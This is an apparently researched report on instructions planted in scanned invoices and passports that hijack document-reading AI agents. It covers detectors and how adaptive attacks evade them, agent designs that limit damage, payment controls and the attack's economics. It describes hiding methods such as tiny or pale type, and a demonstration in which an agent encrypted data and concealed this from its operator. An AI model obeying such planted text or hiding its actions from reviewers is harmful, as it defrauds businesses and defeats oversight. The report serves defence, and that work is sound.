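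| Exposure probe | A state like the one that follows contact with an attack | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | Outside text that the model represents like its operator's instructions | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | A state like that of prompts containing attacks | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

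This is probably because a blatant attack is easy for the model both to recognise and to refuse. PIShield and J-lens detect that recognition. Attention Tracker measures how much the outside text contributes to the answer, which is closer to what an office wants to know, since an office could tolerate a detector that missed attacks its agent would ignore anyway.

These results are for text. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examined image-based detectors for agents that work from screenshots. According to Gupta and Tembey's summary, such a detector could get a near-perfect score from the length, position or appearance of the planted text, without understanding its meaning. On invoices, it might learn to flag small print.

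These methods also need access to the model's internals, which a company has if it runs an open model on its own computers. A company that pays for a commercial model over the internet would have to rely on the vendor.

### Comparing scans and readers

An office could scan the same sheet at different settings, or read it with different programs, and flag any text that appeared in only some of the results. None of these studies tested this method on instructions planted in paper documents, but the reasoning is sound for some attacks. Tiny type may be legible at 600 dots per inch but not at 150, and pale yellow letters may show up in a colour scan but vanish in black and white. Using two OCR programs could also expose words altered to fool one of them, though Song and Shmatikov called it an open problem whether such images also fool other types of OCR model.

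The nearest published test compared different sizes of the same digital image. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) hid words in pictures of foliage, fabric and similar textures. Models usually didn't report the words at 512 by 512 pixels, but often did when the picture was shrunk to 64 by 64. The researchers' detector, ScaleGuard, has a model read the full-size picture and nine smaller versions. It rejects the picture if the model repeatedly finds text in the smaller versions that it didn't find at full size.

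ScaleGuard rejected 28 of 70 attack images and none of 70 clean ones, and the attack's success rate fell from 61.4% to 24.3%. Blurring, compressing or resampling the images before the model read them made almost no difference. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 70 clean images, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%.

ScaleGuard looks for text that appears when an image loses detail. An office would have to reverse that comparison, because tiny print on paper appears when the scanner captures more detail. The reversed test would also flag the legitimate small print at the foot of many invoices, so the software would still have to judge the content of the extra text.

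Ordinary disagreement between readers would cause more false alarms. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) ran two OCR programs on 400,000 old scanned pages and trained the same models to sort the pages by type from each program's text. The models were 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points more accurate with text from Amazon's Textract than with text from Tesseract, so the two programs must often have produced different text from the same page. Larson and Leach expect such programs to disagree most about short, rotated or stamped text, which is common on office documents.

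Combining several readings of a page can catch more attacks, but it also gives a clean page more chances to cause a false alarm. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as found if a model flagged any of three text versions of a web page, the share found by one open model rose from 73.7% to 87.7%.

Comparison works better when the office has a trustworthy copy of the document. *Comparison of scanned administrative document images* (2020) describes software that finds differences between two scanned versions of a document by comparing the recognised words and their images. Its developers tested it on 826 pairs of French payslips. Software like this could show that a signed contract had come back with an extra sentence. It would be less useful for an invoice, which usually arrives without an earlier version.

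Tests on clean or simulated images may also overstate how well these methods would work on real post. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), a vision-language model scored 0.825 on clean digital pages and 0.756 on simulated low-resolution scans, but did much worse on the real scans that the simulation was meant to imitate. The real scans were dirtier, and the documents were longer.

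Comparing different scans of a page, or different programs' readings of it, would not expose an instruction printed in ordinary black type, because the same words would appear in every scan and every reading.

### How many flags are real?

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Let $p$ be the share of pages with a planted instruction, $d$ the share of those that the detector flags, and $f$ the share of clean pages that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged page really contains a planted instruction is

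$$P(\text{planted} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose an office scans a million pages, 10 of which contain a planted instruction. A detector that finds 95% of them, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, flags 9.5 planted pages on average. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 clean pages, so only about 1 in 100 flagged pages contains a planted instruction.

Such a detector may still be useful. If a person needs two minutes to check a flagged page, 1,010 flags take about 34 hours, which is little work for a million pages. But someone who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one.

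All five screenshot detectors in BrowseSafe++ had false alarm rates of 6% or more. ScaleGuard flagged none of its 70 clean images, but that is too few to show a rate as low as 0.1%. With the small screenshot detector from BrowseSafe++, the office would get about 60,800 false alarms and 9 correct flags, so about 1 flag in 6,500 would be correct. Checking them all would take more than 2,000 hours, roughly a year of one person's time. PhantomLint's false alarm rate of 0.092% would be low enough, but its method doesn't work on scans.

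For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a tester would need to run the software on roughly 315,000 clean pages without a single false alarm.

The figure of 10 in a million is an assumption, since nobody has counted planted instructions in business post. Web pages provide some evidence of how detectors behave outside a balanced test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues started with about 1.09 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read and that a classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. Three language models then examined these pages and confirmed a planted instruction in only 5.3% of them, although the phrase list was crude and the models could have been wrong.

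### When the attacker adapts to the detector

Researchers who have tailored attacks to published detectors have usually got past them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), every detector tested failed, even when combined with others.

Results from 2026 also mostly suggest that detectors do worse against attacks designed to evade them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that tailored attacks reduced detection to nearly zero for several detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to abandon its safety rules. ScaleGuard held up better. After Zhao and colleagues retrained their attack once on images that ScaleGuard had missed, the share of attack images it rejected fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. It still cut the attack's success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%, but a determined attacker would retrain more than once.

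*PIShield* reports a more favourable result. In its developers' own tests, the detector rarely missed attacks that they had optimised both to escape it and to control the model, and the paper suggests that these two goals may conflict. The low score that PIShield later got on attacks that Qwen obeyed came from an adapted version, so it doesn't refute this result, but it does suggest that the conflict isn't a general rule.

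An attacker who sends invoices by post gets little feedback, but can test planted instructions on a copy of the office's detector if anyone can buy or download it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that lasting defences tend to rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. An attacker can keep rewording a planted instruction, but it will still arrive in a document from outside the company.

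## How can a document-reading agent be built to limit the damage?

An agent that reads strangers' documents is safest when it has no more privileges than those strangers. TrendAI attributes the success of its passport attack to the agent having more privileges than the customer. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

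### Rebuilding the passport check

Four changes to TrendAI's replica would apply this rule. TrendAI didn't test a rebuilt version, so the effects described here are inferred from how the parts work.

The first change is to take away the reading model's tools. Ordinary software sends the OCR text to the model and receives an answer. The model has no connection to the database, so an instruction to look up other customers fails. The software should also start a fresh session for each passport, so one customer's page can't affect how the model reads the next.

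Read-only access would be a weaker fix, because the agent could still read other customers' records and include them in its answer. A read-only setting can also fail, as it did in TrendAI's attack on login tokens. The agent reached the database through a connector that opened a read-only session and then passed on whatever the agent wrote. The agent's command closed that session and opened an unrestricted one. The flaw had been public since August 2025, but the faulty connector could still be downloaded until early 2026. An office that needs a read-only agent should set the limit in the database account.

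The second change is to accept only typed fields, each with a rule for valid values. A date of birth must be a real date, and a nationality must be on a list of country codes. A rule for "issuing authority" would probably have kept the stolen passport records out of that field. Names are harder to restrict, because a very short instruction might fit within any reasonable length limit.

The model also needs a permitted way to report that a value is missing. Otherwise it may make one up, and a made-up zero on an invoice would pass a type check. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a model that had to return the sum of some prices as a number and returned $0 when the website showed an error page.

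Third, ordinary code writes the record and takes the customer's identity from the login, never from the page or the model's answer. If the model returns someone else's passport number, the code stores it in the submitter's own row, so nobody else's record changes.

The fourth change keeps free text from the page away from any later agent that has tools. Suppose the bank has a second agent that answers customers' questions and can change their addresses. If that agent reads the stored name, an instruction in the name field could reach it weeks later, in data that looks like the bank's own. Instead, the agent can choose which letter to send, and ordinary code can fill in the name without showing it to the agent.

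After all four changes, a planted instruction can still put a false value in a valid field, such as a birth year of 1998 instead of 2010. Software can catch this by reading the passport's machine-readable zone separately and comparing the dates. If the attacker has altered the zone as well, the upload is an ordinary forged passport, which banks had to guard against long before they used AI.

### Separating reading from acting

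*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that give up some of an agent's flexibility for security. In all six, untrusted text that the agent has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The table's last column lists the weaknesses the researchers name or, where they name none, those that follow from the design.

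| Design | How it works | What a planted instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if it chooses on the basis of the document |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any document | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an email |
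| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model reads but has no tools, and another has tools but never sees the text | Change a value that the second model passes on unseen |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the documents | Change values that the program handles |
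| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as the choice of database search |

One of their examples is an agent that finds this month's invoices among many files and emails them to the accounts department. In a simple version, an instruction in one file could make the agent read other files and send them to the attacker. In the map-reduce version, a separate model examines each file and may only answer whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file classed as an invoice, but could have done that by sending a real one.

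Complaints and lawyers' letters don't fit into typed fields, but an office can still limit what happens after a model reads them. A model without tools could assign each letter to one of eight departments, where a person would read it. A planted instruction could then send the letter to the wrong department and do little else.

### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM design with labels on the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later system based on CaMeL, explains the steps.

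1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the task.
2. A second model, without tools, extracts values from untrusted text.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy written in code, which can block the call.

Suppose a clerk asks such a system to pay an invoice. The office's policy could require the bank account number to come from the supplier file. If the program tried to use an account number from the page, the interpreter would block the payment, however convincing the invoice was. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an attacker tries to change the recipient's address.

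Labels help less with the amount, because it has to come from the invoice. An inflated amount would be correctly labeled as coming from the invoice, so the policy would also have to compare it with a purchase order.

Researchers disagree about how much these designs reduce an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss from CaMeL "comparatively modest" on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and office work, and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* reports worse results for CaMeL. The team had to run CaMeL on the older GPT-5 because CaMeL completed far fewer tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol.

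GAAP's developers compared it with CaMeL. Both systems track where data came from, but GAAP can make a new plan partway through a task. On AgentDojo's 97 tasks, GAAP did about as well as an unprotected agent, and CaMeL did worse than both. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 tasks with more surprises, GAAP did 10% worse than the unprotected agent. AgentDyn's developers report that CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks.

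In a separate set of 20 tasks, GAAP blocked all seven kinds of data-stealing attack every time, but completed two fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. When a second language model approved or rejected each tool call instead, five of the seven kinds of attack still worked on some tasks. The second model also read the untrusted text, so the attacker could influence it.

GAAP was also slower and more expensive to run. The average time per task rose from 28 to 188 seconds. Running all 157 AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks cost $80.78 instead of $28.25, or about 51 cents per task instead of 18. An office that processes its invoices overnight could probably accept the added time and cost.

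Invoice processing should suit these designs better than general office work, because the steps are nearly the same each time and a programmer can write the plan once instead of having a model generate it. Agents that click through ordinary programs are harder to protect, because a plan made in advance has to allow for whatever might appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such agents averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo. Microsoft's Payables Agent is of this kind and works through the screens of an accounting program. An agent that could call only a few narrow functions, such as "draft an invoice for this supplier", would be easier to secure.

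### How well do the newest models resist?

The newest models ignore most planted instructions, but results vary widely between models and between tests. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. The security firm Gray Swan tested the model on 37 scenarios, using attacks that had already worked on several other models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with a 9.2% success rate for attackers given 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

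The tests on agents that control a computer through its screen are the most similar to reading a scan, because the model works from images. Attacks on these agents also had the highest success rate in the benchmark against Fable 5.1, at 4.1% after 15 attempts. The table shows three more tests of the same model. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the first two and 10 in the third.

| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with extra safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with extra safeguards |
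|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing, from screenshots or page text | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The extra safeguards are probes that look for planted instructions in what the model reads and, for browsing, a second filter that blocks dangerous actions.

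All the successful attacks in the coding test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1 when a request triggers Anthropic's filter for cyberattacks. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and obeyed none of the attacks. Invoices should rarely trigger the filter, but an office still needs to know which model answers, because 21 of the 29 successful browsing attacks also came through older models.

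Fewer figures are available for other recent models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% against indirect attacks, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If that is the share of attacks the model resisted, about 1 in 35 succeeded. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 has improved at ignoring such commands. It is a cheap model for repetitive work, the kind an office might choose to read its post.

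None of these tests used scanned paper. In the closest document test, by Chen, Tsai and colleagues, attacks tuned over many tries worked on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in nearly half of cases. Fable 5.1 is newer than both models and might do much better.

### Will better training be enough?

The argument for relying on training is that models have become more resistant very quickly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-control test succeeded on 17.8% of first attempts, and in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. The second figure matches 11 out of 14 scenarios, so the test may well have been the same size as the one in which Fable 5.1 failed in 2 out of 14. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", and The Decoder suggested that the model might have solved the problem for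 browser agents.

Developers have also automated the search for weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack OpenAI's other models so that the company can find and fix vulnerabilities before release. Unlike a fixed list of known attacks, the attacker can keep improving as the models do.

TrendAI and David C think the flaw is in the architecture. TrendAI accepts that newer models may refuse particular wordings, but calls hardening the model "necessary but not sufficient", arguing that some wording will work as long as an agent reads an attacker's text and has access to valuable data. David C argues that training can only make prompt injection less likely to succeed, because language models have no boundary between data and instructions. In December 2025, David C saw a good chance that nobody would ever fully fix the problem, and advised against using a language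 model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

Results for Opus 5 support their caution. In Anthropic's coding test, an earlier version of Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts on Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained the attacker longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate on the same 40 scenarios rose to 90.93%. (Opus 4.8 answered some of those requests, but some attacks also worked on Opus 5 itself.) A low success rate can therefore mean that the model is strong or that nobody has yet built a good enough attacker. Fable 5.1's clean record in the harder test is encouraging, but the same doubt applies to it.

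The two views lead to different decisions only if an office treats one measure as a substitute for the other. A well-trained model makes successful attacks rarer, and 0.1% is a poor chance for someone who can send only one sheet at a time. But while an office can verify that the reading model has no database password, it can't verify the 0.1% figure for its own documents, and the vendor may replace the model next month.

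### Payment rules outside the agent

Businesses already use payment limits, call-backs and two-person approval against ordinary fraud. These rules can also limit the damage from a planted instruction if the agent can't change or bypass them. None of these studies tested them for this purpose, so this is an inference from how the rules work.

The payment system or the bank should enforce any payment limit, because a planted instruction may override a limit that is only written in the agent's prompt. The limit should cover daily totals as well as single payments, since an agent limited to $5,000 per payment could still make 20 payments of $4,900. If the daily limit is $20,000 and a person compares the accounts with the bank statement every five working days, the agent could lose at most $100,000 before someone checked. The office could set a much lower limit for suppliers it has never paid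 before.

When a letter gives new bank details for a supplier, someone should phone the supplier to confirm them, using a number that was on file before the letter arrived. A number printed on the letter may belong to a fraudster. Phoning the supplier works equally well whether the letter was meant to fool a clerk or an agent.

With agents, the change in the supplier file has to trigger the call to the supplier. Staff normally call because they have read a letter asking for the change. If a planted instruction makes an agent replace the account number while entering an invoice, nobody has read such a letter, so nobody knows to call. The accounting software should therefore block payments to any changed account until a person records that they made the call. Changes to the supplier's phone number need the same treatment, because otherwise one invoice could change the phone number and another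 could change the bank account a month later.

A call-back confirms only where the money should go, so it won't catch a real supplier that plants an instruction to inflate its own bill. The account number is correct, and the supplier will confirm it.

Under two-person approval, one person prepares a payment and another releases it. If the agent prepares payments, a person has to release them through a login that the agent can't use. For large sums, an office could require two people in addition to the agent. They should check different evidence, for instance the scanned invoice for one and the purchase order and delivery record for the other. If both read the same summary by the agent, a single false sentence can deceive them both. The approval should cover one exact payee, account and amount, so that the agent can't change the payment afterwards.

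### When a human reviewer fails

A person who sees only an agent's summary is relying on the agent, which an attacker may control. In TrendAI's demonstration with email addresses, the agent encrypted them before setting the support ticket's priority, which was its real job. The prompt had told it not to explain its database operations, so the operator saw only a reassuring final sentence. A list of tool calls recorded by the surrounding software would have shown the encryption.

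Too many requests can also make a reviewer careless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. GAAP asked its user an average of 1.5 questions per task, even though it remembered earlier answers. Without that memory, one task produced 57 questions. At 1.5 questions per invoice, an office that processed 200 invoices a day would get 300 questions.

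An office can reduce the work of review by asking a person to check only invoices that involve a new supplier, a changed account, a large payment or an amount that doesn't match the order. Ordinary code should choose these invoices. If the agent chooses them, an instruction planted in an invoice could cause the agent to leave that invoice out.

For those cases, the reviewer should see the scanned page next to the values the software is about to use, with each value's location on the page marked. This makes a false amount easy to spot. It is less reliable for finding the instruction itself, which may be in small print or in a language the reviewer can't read.

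## When does the attack pay?

A planted instruction pays when the average return on a letter is higher than the cost of sending it plus the expected punishment. Nobody has measured that return. Among crimes with good figures, check fraud is the most similar, because check thieves also make money by putting false writing on paper and feeding it into a system that mostly works from images.

### What check thieves earn

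FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, asked banks in February 2023 to put a code word in any report about checks stolen from the mail. FinCEN's *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud* analyses the 15,417 reports that arrived by the end of August, which described about $688 million in transactions. The mean was $44,774 per report and the median was $14,215, because some very large cases raised the mean. The thieves received less than these sums suggest, because the total includes failed attempts and may count some money twice.

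Altered checks made up about 44% of the cases, counterfeits 26% and fraudulently signed checks 20%. Many of the methods were crude. Some thieves crossed out the payee's name and wrote in their own, or covered it with correction fluid. Others changed nothing and signed the back. Banks noted that poor counterfeits were often on the wrong kind of paper, but thieves preferred to deposit checks by phone or at a cash machine, where they didn't have to face a teller.

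Most of these thieves don't work alone. The *H1 2024 Check Fraud Report* (2024) by Recorded Future, a company that sells data on stolen checks, describes suppliers who steal checks and buyers who cash them. They meet on the messaging app Telegram, where half of the stolen checks appear within eight days of being signed. Maimon, a criminologist who also works for a fraud-prevention company, lists collectors, washers, runners and cash-out partners in *Notes from a year inside America's expanding ecosystem of fraud*. Maimon also found that sellers in these markets offer bulk discounts and quality guarantees.

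Stolen checks are cheap. WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, reported prices of $120 to $150 for a personal check and $250 for a business check, or $80 each for 100 or more. OrboGraph's *Stolen Check Prices Drop on the Dark Web* describes a later advertisement offering checks for $15, or $14 in bulk. OrboGraph, which sells fraud-detection software, suggests that thieves have flooded the market, but also relays the view that banks have become better at stopping the checks.

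Supply figures don't settle the question. According to Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report*, the number of stolen-check images on Telegram fell 42% to 1.3 million in 2025, but only because of fewer reposts. The number of different checks rose 3% to 233,000. A 3% rise could hardly explain a 90% fall in price, but the fall began before 2025, and the $15 price comes from a single seller.

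Even before the fall, prices were tiny compared with the amounts on the checks. Maimon (2024), in *We Analyzed $485M in Stolen Checks. Here's What We Found*, catalogued 18,030 checks with a total face value of more than $485 million, or about $26,900 each on average. At $250, a buyer would pay less than 1% of that. Prices are probably so low because stealing a check is much easier than turning it into money.

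A case in Philadelphia supports this. Two postal workers stole thousands of US Treasury checks from sorting machines and sold them to two men who ran Telegram channels. USPS OIG's *Delco Man Sentenced to Six and a Half Years in Prison* (2026), a press release from the Postal Service's inspector general, puts their face value at more than $84 million. Buyers cashed about $11 million of that, or 13%.

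### Where check fraud stands now

Check fraud remains common in the United States, although some measures show a decline. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) surveyed 465 people who manage company finances and found that 58% of organisations experienced attempted or actual check fraud in 2025, more than for any other payment method. The ten-year trend is downward, which AFP thinks is probably because companies write fewer checks. In the survey by Federal Reserve Financial Services, 83% of financial institutions had experienced check washing, though checks' share of payment losses fell slightly.

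Companies keep using checks partly because their vendors require them. In AFP's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026), 72% of the organisations that use checks planned to continue for the foreseeable future, and 68% gave vendor requirements as a reason.

Recent prosecutions show the same trade in several cities.

| Case | Scale | Who took part | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|
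| Philadelphia | $84 million face value | Two postal workers, two sellers | 21 years in total |
| Detroit | More than 10,000 checks, $63 million face value | Two postal workers, two sellers | From one day to 122 months |
| Alabama | Part of a group of channels that sold tens of millions of dollars in checks | A postal worker, a credit union employee, several sellers | 40 to 90 months for the four main defendants |
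| Indianapolis | $20 million scheme, about 6,500 victims | A postal carrier and others | 6½ years for the carrier |

The Philadelphia total is from Newsroom America's *Four Sentenced to 21 Years Combined for $11M Theft* (2026). The Detroit figures are from USPS OIG's *Ringleader Sentenced To 122 Months in Prison* (2026). The longest Detroit prison term also covered money laundering, and the sellers there used one channel for high-value checks and another for low-value ones. The Alabama figures are from *Multiple Defendants Sentenced as Part of Crackdown on Cyber-Enabled Check Fraud*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Alabama, and the Indianapolis figures are from KSL's *Former postal carrier sentenced to more than 6 years*.

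Pape (2026) reports a federal indictment over a ring that allegedly deceived nine institutions, in *Check fraud ring stole $7M from nine banks, credit unions*.

Thieves have had little reason to learn harder methods. FDIC OIG, the inspector general of the agency that insures US bank deposits, describes an Atlanta man who wrote new payees on stolen checks and deposited them at cash machines, using the accounts of people he had recruited on social media. He also sold tutorials. When the Treasury began phasing out paper checks, thieves used the same methods to steal other checks. Maimon (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. David Maimon* that far fewer Treasury checks were on sale, but that more of the checks taxpayers mail to the tax authority were turning up in the same markets.

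### What is one letter worth?

Planted instructions would have to compete with these simple methods. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that an attack on many people must be profitable on average. An attacker who knew the names of users' dogs might get into a few bank accounts, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

For a planted instruction, the average profit per letter is

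$$\pi = p\,q\,V - c - s$$

where $p$ is the chance that the agent obeys, $q$ is the chance that the later controls then fail, $V$ is the value taken, $c$ is the cost of the letter, and $s$ is the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance that a letter leads to punishment, multiplied by how much the punishment would cost the attacker.

Suppose the agent obeys 2% of the time, the later controls fail 5% of the time, and the attacker takes $5,000 when both happen. The average return per letter is 0.02 × 0.05 × $5,000 = $5. If a letter costs $2 and there is no penalty, the attacker makes an average of $3. The table changes one assumption at a time.

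| Assumption | Return per letter | Profit after the $2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $5.00 | $3.00 |
| The bank caps payments at $500 | $0.50 | –$1.50 |
| The agent obeys 0.1% of the time | $0.25 | –$1.75 |
| The later controls fail half the time | $50.00 | $48.00 |
| The attacker takes $88,000 | $88.00 | $86.00 |
| The attacker knows that this office's agent always obeys | $250.00 | $248.00 |

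These cases are invented, and the 2% and 5% are assumptions. The 0.1% is the success rate of a single attempt against Claude Fable 5.1 in Gray Swan's tests, and the $88,000 is roughly the amount on the false invoices in the October 2026 email campaign. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) is the nearest test of attacks made for profit, and it covers customer-service agents. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time in airline support, but only 2% to 6% in areas such as housing and healthcare. So 2% is plausible for some systems and much too low for others.

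In the starting case, the attacker loses money if the most they can take is less than $2,000. A $500 cap is well below that, but it doesn't make a vulnerable agent safe. If the agent obeyed 20% of the time, the return under the cap would be back to $5.

Large payments offer the attacker more money, but they usually get more scrutiny, which lowers $q$. For an $88,000 payment, the return would fall to $5 only if the controls failed less than 0.3% of the time.

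The last row of the table shows how much it helps to know the target. An average of 2% could mean that every agent obeys one letter in 50, or that one office in 50 has an agent that always obeys. In the second case, an attacker who could identify that office would make $248 from a single letter instead of $3. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that criminals generally need either attacks whose costs scale or an efficient way of finding viable targets. A company that announces which invoice software it uses may be helping them find those targets.

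### Preparation and patterns

If the attacker also spends $3,000 on preparation and each letter earns an average of $3 after postage, the attacker needs to send 1,000 letters to break even. On average, only one of them succeeds. If the letters succeed or fail independently, there is a 37% chance that none succeeds and the attacker loses the full $5,000 spent on preparation and postage.

Sending a thousand letters also leaves a pattern. About 20 agents would follow the planted instructions, and the later controls would stop about 19 of the resulting payments. Each of those 19 offices would then have a record of the blocked payment and possibly the letter that caused it. The attacker could use a language model to reword every letter, but the payments would still have to go to a limited number of bank accounts.

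Someone has to collect reports from many offices to see a pattern of attacks. FinCEN could count thefts of checks from the mail because it had given banks a code word to use when reporting them. Offices have no similar arrangement for planted instructions, and an office that finds a strange payment may correct it without reporting it. The company that supplies the agent is probably in the best position to notice a pattern, if its customers report such errors.

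The $3,000 is also an assumption. The technical part of the preparation can be much cheaper. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that a system that develops prompt injections automatically cost about $20 in fees to train, not counting an existing subscription. At $3 a letter, seven letters would cover that. But the attacker also needs a bank account that can't easily be linked to them, and perhaps someone to withdraw the money. Check thieves can already buy such help.

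Even a small risk of prison can make the attack unprofitable. Before preparation costs, the 1,000 letters earn $3,000. If the attacker would give up $300,000 to avoid a prison sentence, a 1% chance of that sentence cancels the gain. This assumes the attacker weighs the risk realistically, which the people in the check cases may not have done.

A payment cap doesn't limit what an attacker can gain from an instruction that steals data. According to Maimon, a complete stolen identity can cost only a few dollars. If an agent handed over 1,000 customer records worth $3 each, the attacker would gain $3,000, but one record would be worth barely more than the stamp. Limiting how many records the agent can read therefore limits the attacker's gain, just as a payment cap does for fraudulent payments.

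### Why not commit an ordinary fraud?

Stolen checks look much more profitable than the letters in the starting case. If buyers of a $5,000 check did as well as those in Philadelphia, who cashed 13% of the face value, they would collect about $650 on average, or 130 times the return on the letter. The comparison is rough, because the Philadelphia checks came from the Treasury, and the buyer has to pay helpers and faces a serious risk of prison. Still, it suggests that a thief who already knows how to cash stolen checks would have little reason to switch to letters.

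False invoices are another alternative. AFP estimates that one in five attempts at payment fraud succeeds, compared with one in 1,000 for the letters. AFP's figure must leave out attempts that companies never noticed, so it isn't a fair guide to a new fraudster's chances. But ordinary deception can work very well. One company told AFP that a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent false invoices, which passed all the normal approval steps.

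However, someone already sending false invoices can add a planted instruction at almost no extra cost. The paper, the postage and the bank account are already paid for, so the instruction only has to bring in more money than it loses by making the invoice look suspicious. The attackers in the October 2026 campaign did this by email. A dishonest supplier that posts real invoices every month is in a similar position, though the invoice identifies it. Because these attackers don't have to recover an extra $2 per letter, the attack could pay at a much lower success rate.

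### Paper or email?

Email is a better channel than paper for most attackers, mainly because sending more of it costs almost nothing. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* points out that ten million phishing emails cost hardly more to send than five million. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade shares after reading the news, puts the cost of generating a false item at less than a cent, with no added cost for each extra victim.

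The difference matters most when an office has a payment cap. With the $500 cap, the average return is 50 cents per message. That is a loss on a $2 letter, but a profit on an email that costs a tenth of a cent. Even if filters stopped 95% of the emails, the remaining return of 2.5 cents would still cover the cost.

| | Paper | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more message | About $2 in the example | Almost nothing |
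| Delivery | Days | Seconds |
| Feedback | Perhaps only whether money arrives | Replies and delivery failures, often within minutes |
| Evidence left behind | The sheet, the envelope, the printer's marks and the place of posting | Message headers and account records, possibly in another country |
| Filtering | Usually none before the scanner | Spam and phishing filters |
| Trust | Perhaps higher, because a posted invoice looks like ordinary business | Lower among trained staff, except when it comes from a known account |

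Apart from the costs, the table's entries are inferred from how the two channels work, not from an experiment. None of these studies tested whether clerks or agents trust a scanned letter more than an email. Staff hear many warnings about email, and 70% of the organisations in AFP's survey that had experienced fraud named email as a source. A scanned letter may also enter the accounting system from the office's own scanner, which could make it look like an internal file.

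Speed helps an attacker learn which attacks work, as well as send more of them. *AutoPI* (2026) describes a system that used two graphics processors to make about 100 test attacks a minute on an AI agent. An attacker who works by post can also test attacks this way, but the software company may update the agent before the letters arrive.

Language models are also making attacks cheaper to tailor. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) judged that its own examples were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but expected falling prices to change that soon. Lower prices would help attackers research a target and write a convincing invoice, whether they send it by email or on paper. They wouldn't reduce postage, so email's advantage over paper should grow for mass attacks and matter less for carefully chosen ones.

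### Who would still use paper?

Insiders have the strongest reason to use paper. A mailroom employee can put a sheet in the scanner tray without postage, and may know which wording the agent obeys and which payments nobody checks. If the agent obeys half the time and nobody reviews payments under $1,000, a sheet with instructions to pay $900 would bring in $450 on average. The insider can also see what happened and try again. But few people have access to the tray, so investigators would have a short list of suspects.

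In AFP's survey, only 3% of the organisations that had experienced fraud named an insider as a source. That figure covers only their own staff and the frauds they discovered. In the same group, 20% named interference at the Postal Service. In Alabama, the seller of stolen checks paid a postal worker a share of the profits. A fraudster could bribe a mailroom clerk in the same way.

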